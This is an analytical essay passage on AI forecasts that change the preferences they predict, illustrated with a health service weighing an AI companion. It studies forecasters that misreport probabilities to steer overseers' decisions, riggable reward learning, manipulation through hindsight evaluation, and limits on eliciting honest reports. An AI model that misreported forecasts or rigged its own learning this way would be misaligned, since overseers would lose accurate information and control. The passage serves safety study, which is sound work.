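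(0.3 + 0.5q)(1 − q)² + (0.7 − 0.5q)q² = 0.3 − 0.1q

so it keeps improving as *q* rises. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24. Announcing 1 gives 0.20, although the true probability would then be 0.8. An AI trained to get the best score would overstate demand by 20 points and, in doing so, raise demand by 20 points above the honest forecast.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with the equivalent of the Brier score, errors above 5–10% were common. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, they can design a rule that makes the best report as close to a fixed point as they like, but they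 prove that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes. This seriously restricts forecasts of preferences, because even a simple survey might ask whether people want more, less or the same amount of AI company.

Some other arrangements, including prediction markets like those in Hanson's futarchy, do lead to fixed points or close to them. But a market that settled on 0.8 in the three-point example would be no more accurate than one that settled on 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that overseers could use such forecasters only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. When the forecast is about preferences, the overseers would have to decide which preferences are desirable for people to have.

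### Competition between forecasters

Overseers could instead ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take, so that their reaction to the forecast is part of the question. A single forecaster could still steer them. Hudson explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which fits the health service. Suppose the board wants users to see more of their friends. The companion would achieve this with probability 0.5, and a telephone helpline with probability 0.25. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and a higher score is better.

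If the forecaster honestly reports the companion's probability as 0.5, the board chooses the companion and the expected score is −0.69, the lowest possible for an honest forecast. If the forecaster instead claims that the probability is only 0.2, the board chooses the helpline, for which the forecaster has honestly reported 0.25, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Because the board never launches the companion, it never discovers the lie. Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem can't be solved with one forecaster if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the board always takes the action that looks best.

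Hudson's solution is to make two or more forecasters compete. If *a* is the action taken and s(i, a) is forecaster *i*'s ordinary score for its prediction about that action, its joint score is

s(i, a) − the average of s(j, a) over the other forecasters *j*

The joint scores always add up to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the board towards the helpline, because an easier question raises the rival's score as well. Lying about the companion can also let the rival score higher. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the board considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster gives the companion 0.2 and its rival gives the true 0.5, the board launches the companion and the rival wins by about 0.22 on average.

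Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium under zero-sum scoring, the board chooses the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and that no other kind of scoring achieves this. In an equilibrium, no forecaster could raise its expected score by changing only its own report. In experiments in a simple simulated environment, zero-sum training made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

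The main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and cares only about its score, and that the forecasters have reached an equilibrium. But two AIs trained on similar data may share a mistake, and then neither can improve its score by correcting the other. The theorem also assumes that the board has a complete and unchanging ranking of the outcomes. If board members become fond of an AI's company while testing the companion, "the action the board prefers" could mean the action they preferred before this change or the one they prefer after it.

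Separate forecasts for each action also don't account for the forecast's effect on users who read it. Once the board has decided to launch, the share of people who want AI company may still depend on the figure it publishes. Two competing forecasters who expect the board to publish 0.2 will both predict 0.2, and two who expect it to publish 0.8 will both predict 0.8. Either way, they are honest and score zero. So Hudson's method removes the incentive to steer the board's decision, but it doesn't determine which accurate figure the public will hear.

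### The Scientist AI's answer

Consequence-invariant training is meant to leave LawZero's Predictor with no reason to steer anyone, but it doesn't settle what the system should answer when the answer will change the outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking, for many values of *q*, what the probability of an event would be if the system *were* to output *q*, even though it may give a different answer. For a query about event *y* in context *x*, Bengio and colleagues call an output *q* consistent if

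q = Q(y | x, do(output = q))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate, and "do" means that the output is set from outside rather than treated as evidence about the world. In the three-point example, an accurate Predictor would return 0.2 when asked about an output of 0.3, so 0.3 is not consistent. The search would find 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The surrounding code, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, would then choose one by explicit criteria that people can audit. If no consistent answer exists, the Scaffold can choose one that comes as close as possible.

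This removes the motive for the dishonest forecast of 1 in the scoring example, because the Predictor gains nothing from a more predictable public. Getting the hypothetical answers right is difficult, and Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem. The board will publish only one figure, so it will observe only one point on the curve R. The Predictor must infer the rest from how people reacted to other announcements.

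The choice between consistent answers still matters even if every hypothetical answer is right. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to the consequences, such as by taking the answer that "commits the least about the future". In the example, the natural choice is 0.5, since it leaves the most uncertainty about any one person. The Scaffold would not be choosing 0.5 to favour AI companions, but half the population would come to want them because of a rule about uncertainty. 0.5 is also the least stable answer. If the board later published a survey result of 0.49 and kept updating it, the share would fall to 0.2.

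Bengio and colleagues also allow the Scaffold to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. This criterion deliberately takes consequences into account. If the designers define harm as widespread craving for AI company, the Scaffold will choose 0.2. If they define it as lonely people turning down a service that could help them, it may choose 0.8. The rule of least commitment affects what people want just as much, but it looks like a technical detail. The harm criterion seems better for oversight, because the board can see that it is making a value judgement and argue about it.

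### Reporting a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that choosing one of several self-fulfilling answers is already an act, and that an AI might learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to choose. Heitzig objects to trying to avoid this problem by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because the person asking will read it, so the answer would describe the wrong world. For example, suppose 45% of people would want AI companions if the board published nothing, but only 35% would once it published that figure.

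Heitzig would have the AI report a set of values, chosen by a rule that people set in advance. The set must remain correct if readers act on only part of it. Many sets may pass this test, and the rule selects the smallest. When the answer has to be an interval, it is simple to find if a higher announcement never lowers the result and people never react to a range more extremely than they would to some single figure within it. The interval then runs from the share expected with no announcement to the fixed point that repeated updating would reach from there.

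In the example, a starting share of 0.45 leads to 0.35 and then to 0.2, so the AI would report "20% to 45%". If the starting share were 0.55, it would report "55% to 80%". The AI has no discretion in either case, but its report depends heavily on the starting share. Here, a ten-point error in estimating what people would want without an announcement is enough to change the report to a range that doesn't overlap the correct one.

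Heitzig finds the same sensitivity in an example about a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would come true if announced, but the smallest set omits the two optimistic figures because the baseline is 0.4. A more even-handed version covers the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. In the companion example, that version would give "20% to 80%", which is fair to all three fixed points but not very informative. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision" and notes that either version would leave the AI with nothing to choose.

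The proposal deals with the AI's discretion, as intended. Heitzig doesn't try to remove the forecast's influence, on the grounds that people consult forecasts to be influenced by them. That is reasonable for a founder who asked the question herself, but less reassuring for people who come across the health service's forecast in the news, since the range the board publishes may still affect what they want.

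The board could also keep the forecast private. In that case, 45% of people would come to want AI companions, and the board could use that figure without changing it. But choosing to withhold the forecast also affects what people want, because publishing 0.2 would have produced a population with different preferences. Secrecy would also prevent the public from checking the forecast behind the decision.

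### Models that succeed by changing behaviour

Philosophers and sociologists of science have asked whether a model has failed if it changes what it describes. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's distinction between models that people merely use, models that change behaviour, and models whose use makes the world more like the model. The standard example of the third kind is the Black–Scholes–Merton model of option prices, which became more accurate as traders adopted it. The three-point example is an extreme case, in which each of three incompatible forecasts would make itself true.

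Accuracy may also be the wrong test. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) examines the Covid-19 model from Imperial College London, which may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. The paper argues that such influence can make a model worse at predicting an epidemic, but that the model can succeed in another sense by changing the epidemic's course. For example, a forecast of many deaths may succeed in this sense if it leads people to stay at home and fewer die than it predicted.

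People wanted to avoid dying of Covid-19 both before and after they heard the forecast, so they could judge its effects by a standard that it had not changed. An announcement about AI companions, however, changes how many people want them. If a health service announced 0.2 and thereby kept most people from craving AI company, it might want to defend the announcement as a success in the same way, and most people might be glad of it. But if it announced 0.8, most people would want AI companions and might be just as glad of that announcement.

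## Using the predicted approval of future people

Overseers may be tempted to count people's later approval in favour of an action, especially when the outcome is hard to judge in any other way. Suppose the AI forecasts that, thirty years after the companion service launches, most people will count an AI among their closest friends and consult it before they marry. The board would struggle to score that outcome, because its members would be judging a way of life they have never seen by the friendships of their own time. The people living that way will understand it much better, so asking the AI whether they will approve seems sensible, even modest.

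But this turns the value judgement into another forecast. If the board sets V(o) equal to the probability that the people in outcome *o* will approve of it, the expected value of action *a* becomes

Σₒ P(o|a) · P(approve|o, a) = P(approve|a)

The AI supplies everything in this formula, and the board only picks the action with the highest number. Suppose users who crave AI company would approve of the service with probability 0.95, and other users with probability 0.7. If 60% of users come to crave it, predicted approval is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.85. A redesign that caused no craving would score only 0.7, so the board would choose the version that causes craving. This rule is the final-preferences standard in a form that is easier to adopt by accident, because it looks like a question of fact.

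### Leaving hard questions to wiser people

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, defend a more careful kind of deference, though their report for the Alignment Research Center is mainly about how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. In their example, an AI guards a diamond by choosing among plans too complicated for people to follow. People watch a predicted video of each plan's result and approve the plans that look good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, would look good too. Since the AI predicted the video correctly, it presumably has some internal representation of the tampering. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses this knowledge to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

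Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow" questions, which people already understand and could answer clearly if they knew what had happened. One example is whether someone is alive and fed. This leaves out questions that may take new concepts to answer, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. They hope that narrow answers will be enough, because if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, those wiser people can settle the hard questions.

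Getting honest answers remains difficult even for narrow questions. A system might learn to report what is true or what its human evaluators would believe, and its answers will be the same either way as long as the evaluators are right. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee that it will be honest, even if all the feedback during training is correct. If the evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will repeat those mistakes. In one of their examples, an engineer trains an AI to spot faulty code. Once the faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, the AI may report what the engineer would have thought.

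The theorem doesn't show how likely this is. It covers training methods that treat equally capable systems alike, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings or favour honest reporters in some other way. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as the Scientist AI. The danger for the board lies in questions whose answers surveys can't check. A survey will eventually show whether users approve of the companion, but it may not show whether the companion has been hiding messages from their friends.

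### Foresight and hindsight

Even an honest reporter could fail to warn people about manipulation, which Christiano and colleagues illustrate with an advertisement. A brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and starts making lots of them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong, even to the viewer. A narrow reporter need not raise an alarm, because it is allowed to treat the effect as chance when people don't understand how the advertisement works.

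*Foresight evaluation* means judging a predicted outcome before taking the action. *Hindsight evaluation* means judging the outcome afterwards, using the views of people who have lived with it. A viewer who sees a prediction that the advertisement will lead them to devote their life to paperclips would rather not watch it, but after watching it, they are delighted that they did. An AI that learned from hindsight evaluations would have some reason to show people the advertisement and no reason to warn them about it.

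In the follow-up post *Importance of foresight evaluations within ELK*, Uesato (2022) points out that the report's basic training method combines hindsight and foresight. The AI learns to predict the results of its actions by observing past results, and people then judge the predicted results before they happen. Uesato argues that this second step protects people from subtle manipulation. If they judged the results afterwards instead, training would favour whatever actions made them say good things later.

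### How foresight slides into hindsight

The paperclip example is unusually easy, because anyone can see that something has gone wrong with a person who lives for paperclips. Uesato expects real futures to be more confusing, with new technologies, ideologies and social norms. Evaluators who can't tell whether such a future is good may rank it by how happy its people seem. They would then be relying on the judgment of people whom the action would change, even though the evaluation happens before the action. Uesato calls this "hindsight creep". Christiano agreed that people today couldn't judge realistic futures, and said that he and his coauthors privately call the bad ones "flourishing-prime" because they are hard to tell from flourishing.

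The same thing can happen through the evidence that evaluators receive. If the AI predicts what cameras would record in people's homes and streets, evaluators can form their own opinion of what they see, but if it predicts reports that those people will write, evaluators depend on the writers' opinion. In the extreme case, the AI predicts a single rating, and the evaluators can only copy it.

The companion's board could easily make this mistake. Its papers might include predictions of attendance figures, user interviews and a satisfaction score, and busy members would probably turn to the score first. To keep their judgement in foresight, they would need to look at how users will spend their evenings, whom they will see and what happens when they try to stop, and decide what they think of that life before reading what the users think of it.

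### Evaluators from outside the outcome

One of the fixes Christiano and colleagues propose in the report is *decoupled evaluation*, in which people in one possible future judge a different one. The judges would question today's AI about what it predicts for that other future, much as people today would question it about a proposed plan. In practice, the AI would predict the judges' verdict, since nobody can interview them.

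The table gives invented scores out of 10 for two futures.

| Who gives the scores | Future with the companion | Future without it |
|---|---|---|
| The people living in each future | 9 | 6 |
| People from a future with more volunteer callers | 3 | 6 |
| People from a future full of commercial chatbots | 8 | 4 |

If the people in each future score their own lives, the future with the companion gets 9 and the future with volunteer callers gets 6. An AI could widen this gap by making users easier to please. If people from the future with volunteer callers score both futures, the one with the companion gets 3 and their own gets 6. The AI then gains nothing by making users easier to please, because the users' own satisfaction no longer counts.

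Decoupling therefore removes the reward for manipulating the people in the outcome. It doesn't determine who should judge instead, and people from the future full of chatbots would approve the companion by 8 to 4. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that outside judges may not share the preferences of anyone in the world they are judging. Uesato adds that these judges face much the same difficulty as people today, since the other future may be just as strange to them. Christiano answers that they will at least have learned a great deal by then.

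### Choosing a slightly later judge

The report's way of finding suitable judges is to have each person choose only the next one. It works like this:

1. A person today compares the people who could take over the decision, usually possible versions of the same person tomorrow. H₁ might be the version who exists if the AI locks the door tonight, and H₁′ the version who exists if it doesn't. If H₁′ has missed a meal and H₁ hasn't, the person will probably choose H₁.
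2. The AI predicts whom H₁ would choose as the next delegate, H₂, then whom H₂ would choose as H₃, and so on.
3. After many steps, the chain reaches a delegate who has had time to understand the strange future that the first person couldn't judge.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts this last delegate would like best.

Each delegate only has to judge a short period, such as the next 24 hours, and can pick somebody else who seems wiser. A board member could tell in advance whether tomorrow's version of themselves would have slept, eaten and spoken freely to friends. Nobody would have to decide today whether marriages should depend on an AI's advice.

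The arrangement still relies heavily on forecasts, because every delegate exists only as a prediction when the AI acts. Christiano and colleagues argue that the AI needs to predict little more than that distant people will be unhappy if they have lost control of their own future. The AI can then keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf and wait for instructions. For the health service, this would probably favour a trial, which later boards could end, over a permanent commitment. This approach would not show whether close friendships with AI are good.

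Small mistakes can also accumulate. Christiano and colleagues compare the chain to a bucket brigade, in which people pass water from hand to hand. If each daily step had a 0.1% chance of an unnoticed mistake that no later delegate could correct, the chance of a year without such a mistake would be 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. Over five years, it would be about 16%.

Unlike a chain of delegates, a chain of ordinary forecasts can be checked against what happens. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun suggests replacing a three-month election forecast with a series of one-month forecasts. In August, the AI predicts what it will predict in September about its own October forecast, and only the October forecast is about the election itself. Developers reward each forecast for matching the next one, and the last for matching the result in November. Arun calls this final check essential, because otherwise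 the forecasts could be arbitrary as long as they agreed with one another. In a chain of delegates, each may approve of the next, and the last may approve of the outcome, without any observation that would show whether they ended up with good values.

### Comparing futures that look equally good

Judging one day at a time does not protect against the paperclip advertisement, because the day after watching it, the viewer is fed, rested and apparently unchanged. The report proposes comparing many versions of the viewer without trying to detect the manipulation.

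Beforehand, the viewer has no strong preference among the many advertisements that could fill those ten seconds, so the versions of the viewer who would result from them look equally acceptable as delegates. If the AI predicts what each version would conclude after five years, it will find that nearly all of them think a life of making paperclips is a bad idea, and that only the version who saw the marketer's choice disagrees.

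Suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. One manipulates its viewer into scoring the paperclip life at +10, and the viewers of the other 999 score it at −5. The average is (10 − 999 × 5)/1000 = −4.985, so the AI should not help bring about that life. Nobody needs to know how the advertisement works, or even that it is manipulative, to reach this result. The method relies on manipulation being rare, on the grounds that it normally happens only when somebody has chosen an action very carefully.

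That makes it less useful for the companion. If most of the 1,000 acceptable designs the board considers leave users craving AI company, the comparison will give that craving more weight. Adding futures without any companion could reverse the average, but the board would then have to decide how many futures of each kind to include, much as it had to choose a baseline for measuring influence.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a marketer that is a separate AI. The viewer's own AI must then estimate what would have happened had the marketer chosen differently, and they say it is very unclear whether people can get reliable answers to such questions. The viewer's AI may also be less capable than the marketer. They hope it could still reason in general terms about what an opponent would try to do, even if it could not work out the particular trick.

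Their example about air shows that the unusual conclusion is sometimes the right one. Suppose people can think clearly only in air very close to normal, and that in any other air they go mad too gradually for an observer to notice. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them. The few who stayed sane would reach unusual conclusions, as the manipulated viewer does, and the average would favour the conclusions of the mad.

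To deal with this, Christiano and colleagues would trust the average unless there is a good argument against it, such as evidence that one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They don't automatically favour the default outcome, because it may include other people's attempts at manipulation. Favouring the conditions people are adapted to seems right for air. It is harder to apply to social life, where it would count against AI companions for being new, as it once would have counted against schools and telephones.

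### Which influences people want

Uesato concludes that people need much better ways of judging strange futures in advance. Christiano disagrees because he thinks the chain should require only the judgement people already use to decide what to do tomorrow. Someone in 2028 can say whether 2029 looks good, and then someone in 2029 can say whether 2030 does. People's reasoning would not have to improve as fast as AI does, as long as AI protects them while they take their time.

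Christiano would have people draw up something like a list of the influences they want and avoid the rest, rather than inspect each influence for signs of manipulation. Ordinary food, air and daily life would be obvious candidates for the list. This approach is cautious, and it doesn't require them to define manipulation.

Conversation with other people is harder to put on the list. Christiano credits Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, with the worry that people form their views partly through social processes in which they compete. Suppose two friends argue about whether to use the companion, and each has an AI adviser helping to make the case. The friends want to influence each other and be open to influence. They may not want the most persuasive sentence an AI can find, but a conversation containing such sentences looks the same from outside. Banning such conversations would cut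 people off from one of the main ways they become wiser.

Christiano admits that relying on a chain of near-future selves is a little scary, but thinks it is no worse than how people live now. People already make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and they have to trust tomorrow's self to choose well for the day after. Christiano and colleagues call the risk "essentially inevitable", and add that if future people can't work out what to do with all the tools they will have, there is little hope that anyone else can.

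This is a persuasive defence against the charge that AI creates an entirely new problem, but it is less reassuring about an AI that changes people steadily. If the effect that Kirk and colleagues measured built up evenly over the trial's twenty sessions, each session added about 0.3 points to the wish for AI company. A user comparing today with tomorrow would hardly notice the change, and each new delegate would judge the next step by slightly altered preferences. Preferences also changed gradually before AI, but a service that holds the same sort of conversation with everyone, every weekday, could push a whole population in one direction.

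### Learning values without steering them

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give a formal test for whether an AI is learning what people want or changing what they want. They study an AI that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. In their example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and decides by asking one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 and as a doctor 1, because banking is the easier goal to satisfy.

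A learning process is *unriggable* if the learner's choice of actions cannot change the expected result of learning. With two possible goals and an answer that settles the matter, this means that

P(learn "banker" | ask mother) = P(learn "banker" | ask father)

It is *uninfluenceable* if the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are still open to influence. The result depends on what the child believes about the parents:

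| The child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

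If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals the same fact. If they answer independently, the child can't favour banking in advance, but the choice of parent still sometimes decides the career. In the last case, the child picks a career by picking a parent, and will ask the mother. The child will ask her even if doing so means losing 1 point whichever career is right, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

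A riggable learner may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents in a small gride where money lay in one direction and a stethoscope in the other, and each move subtracted 0.1 from the score. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. An agent that didn't ask remained undecided, so it took the money and gave itself a score of 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). Under the correct goal, its score was −0.1. An AI that expected a public consultation to make its task harder would have a similar reason not to hold one.

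Being unriggable is not enough either. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half under either rule, so the process is unriggable. The AI will still change the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

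The predicted approval of users fails the test. If the board adopts whatever standard a user holds after a year, the AI can launch the service and so raise the probability of the more favourable standard, from 30% to 60% in the earlier example.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate the method with the example of an envelope. If an AI is told to maximise whatever reward function somebody *will* write in the envelope in an hour, it can write one itself. It gains nothing by doing this if it is instead told to maximise what somebody *would have written* if nobody had turned it on. For the companion, this would mean using the preferences that users would have had without the service, with all the weaknesses of that baseline.

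The chain of delegates passes part of the test. If the AI works through the chain once, the same final delegate judges every action it is considering, so no action can improve its own score by changing the judge. But if the AI builds a new chain each year, each new chain begins with people its earlier actions have influenced. Keeping the first chain permanently would prevent this, but the AI would then ignore anything people learn that it failed to predict.

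Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, a great deal must be worked out rigorously in advance, including exactly what counts as asking someone. The board turned to future people because it could not settle such things in advance, but it could still settle a few before the launch, such as who will be consulted, when, and with what questions, and leave the answers open. The AI could then no longer choose which parent to ask, but it could still influence the answers of both through a year of daily conversations.

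## How far forecasts of preference change can be trusted

Overseers have good reason to rely on a forecaster whose past forecasts came true. A weather service can build such a record within months, because it forecasts tomorrow's rain and then measures it. An AI that forecasts what people will want faces four obstacles.

No one can score a forecast of what users will want in ten years until the ten years have passed, and developers will have replaced the AI that made the forecast long before then. The AI could build a record sooner by forecasting next month's preferences, but skill at that may not carry over to ten-year forecasts.

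The board can't observe a preference directly. It relies on what people say, and they may answer differently in an interview than on a web form.

The board sees only the results of what it chose to do, as with any forecast that depends on an action. A randomised trial that withholds the companion from some people can partly make up for this, provided the effect appears before the trial ends and the two groups don't influence each other.

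The forecaster may also have helped cause the result, especially if the same AI writes the companion's replies. If it forecasts a craving and the craving follows, the board can't tell from that alone whether the AI understood the users or steered them.

### How well people predict their own changes

The board could ask users how they expect to change, but people don't seem to be very good at predicting this. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some recalled what they had been like ten years earlier, and others predicted what they would be like in ten years. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, since both concern the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. This was true of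 personality, basic values such as security and success, and preferences such as a favourite kind of music. In an experiment with 170 people, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years ago perform in the coming week.

To test whether the older people had exaggerated how much they had changed, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On an index where a higher number means less change, actual change was 0.52, remembered change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. That suggests people remembered accurately and predicted too little change, but the surveys used different questionnaires, which Jarrett (2013) considered a serious weakness in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*. Jarrett also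 called the concert comparison unfair, because fans of an old favourite may have seen the band many times already or disliked its later albums.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler problem, which the blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example. Someone scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to change by 15 points, but doesn't know in which direction. Their best single prediction is (35 + 65)/2 = 50, which looks like a prediction of no change. The questions about preferences may have a similar flaw. If everyone has a 40% chance of getting a new best friend within ten years, "the same friend" is the best guess for each person, but 40% of those guesses will be wrong. Quoidbach and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and they still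 found a gap. The blog post concludes that any real effect is probably much smaller than the original paper suggested.

A board could make the same mistake with an AI by asking it for one expected figure per user. The AI may then forecast no change for people who are almost certain to change. The board should instead ask for the probability of each possible change.

Studies that followed the same people over time have had mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) asked 155 students to predict their personality and values a year ahead, and 203 graduating students to do so four months ahead. On average, participants changed considerably more than they had predicted, and were especially bad at foreseeing a decline in traits that most people want more of. On one 100-point personality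 measure, students whose scores fell by an average of 12 points had predicted a rise of nearly 4, while those whose scores rose by an average of 13 had predicted a rise of nearly 8. Grouping students by how their scores changed exaggerates this contrast. Still, if the pattern extends to the companion, the users it harms will be the least likely to expect that harm.

In contrast, Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 American adults and found that most either accurately predicted or overestimated the change in their life satisfaction. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that average satisfaction had stayed level only because some people's gains cancelled other people's losses, and that individuals had changed more than they predicted. Harris and Busseri's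 figures are consistent with both readings, since 38% of participants predicted the right amount of change, 36% too little and 26% too much.

The tendency may also depend on who is predicting and what they predict. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected to change less than they remembered changing, but Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* reports that people underestimate changes in personality far more consistently than changes in health, identity or leisure.

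### When a changed answer is not a changed preference

Surveys can overstate how much people change, because people sometimes answer the same question differently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which recurred within and across sessions over up to two weeks. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answer to the same comparison about 6–20% of the time. They were less consistent when the choice was harder.

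This instability also limited how well AI models could predict participants' choices. The models' error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For the least stable group, errors tended to increase with the number of questions between the training data and the test.

Keswani and colleagues could not tell how much of the instability was a real change of mind. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which might mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were getting tired. An AI should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but a record of choices doesn't show which case it is.

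This could mislead the board. Suppose every user has a settled opinion about whether AI companionship is a good thing, but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. Then 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of users will answer differently in two surveys a year apart, although nobody has changed their mind. A control group would show the same 18%, so a randomised trial could still measure the companion's average effect, but it couldn't identify the users whose preferences had really changed.

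Noise may also explain part of the apparent illusion about future selves. It inflates the difference between two surveys but has less effect on a prediction that people make in the same sitting as the first survey. Molouki and colleagues used two personality questionnaires, and the more reliable one was their only measure that didn't fit the general pattern of underestimated change.

### How well language models predict opinion

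Language models have some success at predicting what people want now. Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. However, a model could do well on this test and still be unable to predict how people's preferences will change.

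The most direct test of such forecasts is *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026), which uses the General Social Survey, a record of American opinion since 1972. Ghenis gives a model the survey's results up to a certain year, asks it to predict a later result, and compares the prediction with what respondents said.

In the longest of these tests, OpenAI's model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received figures up to 2010 and predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figures. Opinion had changed on 15 of the questions, and the model got the direction right on 14.

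These results are less impressive on closer inspection. For 14 of the 16 questions, the model predicted a shift of only 2 or 3 points, whereas opinion moved by about 9 points on average. Support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44% to 60%, for example, and the model predicted 46%. Much of its success therefore came from predicting the direction of change and adding a small amount. The model may also have had more information than the test assumed. Its training data ran to September 2021, so they could not have included the 2024 answers, but they could have included reports of survey results from the years after 2010. Ghenis acknowledges this risk. If they did, the comparison with the 2010 figures was unfair, because the simple method used no information from after 2010.

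A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey began. Given figures up to 2021, the model predicted that 69% of Americans would say there was nothing wrong with same-sex relations, with a 90% range of 66–72%. The actual figure was 55%. Acceptance had risen for decades and the model continued the trend, but acceptance had fallen since 2021. Repeating the 2021 figure of 62% would have halved the error. GPT-4o also predicted 73% support for legal marijuana, with a range of 70–76%, but the actual figure was 68.5%.

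Some of the apparent reversal may come from a change in how the survey was conducted. Interviewers asked the questions face to face until 2020, and the survey has since moved mainly online, where people may be franker about sensitive subjects. Ghenis does not correct for this statistically because the survey's organisers have not published a correction. A forecast can therefore score worse because it did not anticipate the change in format.

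Ghenis suggests that such reversals may be short-term noise, and that it matters more what people would value if they were prosperous, well informed and had time to reflect. That may be the more important question, but no survey can check an answer to it. If a reversal doesn't count against the forecast, it is unclear what would. The forecasts for later dates are also hard to disprove. One 80% range for the share of Americans who will support legal marijuana in 2050 runs from 57% to 103%.

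Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may forecast better. But a newer model's training data usually extends to a later date, which leaves fewer known results for testing it fairly. To build a track record on slow changes in opinion, its developers would have to wait for several more rounds of the survey, and by then they would probably want to use another model.

Other tests cover shorter periods, which avoids the wait for results. *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated social-media users with the language model Mistral-7B. The simulation followed average opinion closely during the Covid-19 pandemic and an election, while four older mathematical models smoothed out most of the changes in opinion. The simulated users responded to information about what they had been exposed to, and a board planning a new service would have to forecast that exposure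 as well.

Experiments may be the best way to build a track record, because they produce results quickly and include a control group. Ghenis cites earlier research in which GPT-4's predictions of effects in social science experiments correlated at 0.85 with the actual results. That is a strong result, but it shows only that the model generally predicted larger effects where the actual effects were larger, and it could still have overestimated all of them.

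### How strongly AI changes beliefs, attitudes and actions

A forecast of the companion's effects also needs evidence about how much AI can change people. Most of that evidence concerns *beliefs* (what people think is true) and *attitudes* (how far they favour something, such as a policy or a candidate). Either can change while a person's deeper values stay the same. For example, someone who values honesty may turn against a politician after learning that the politician lied.

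Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months.

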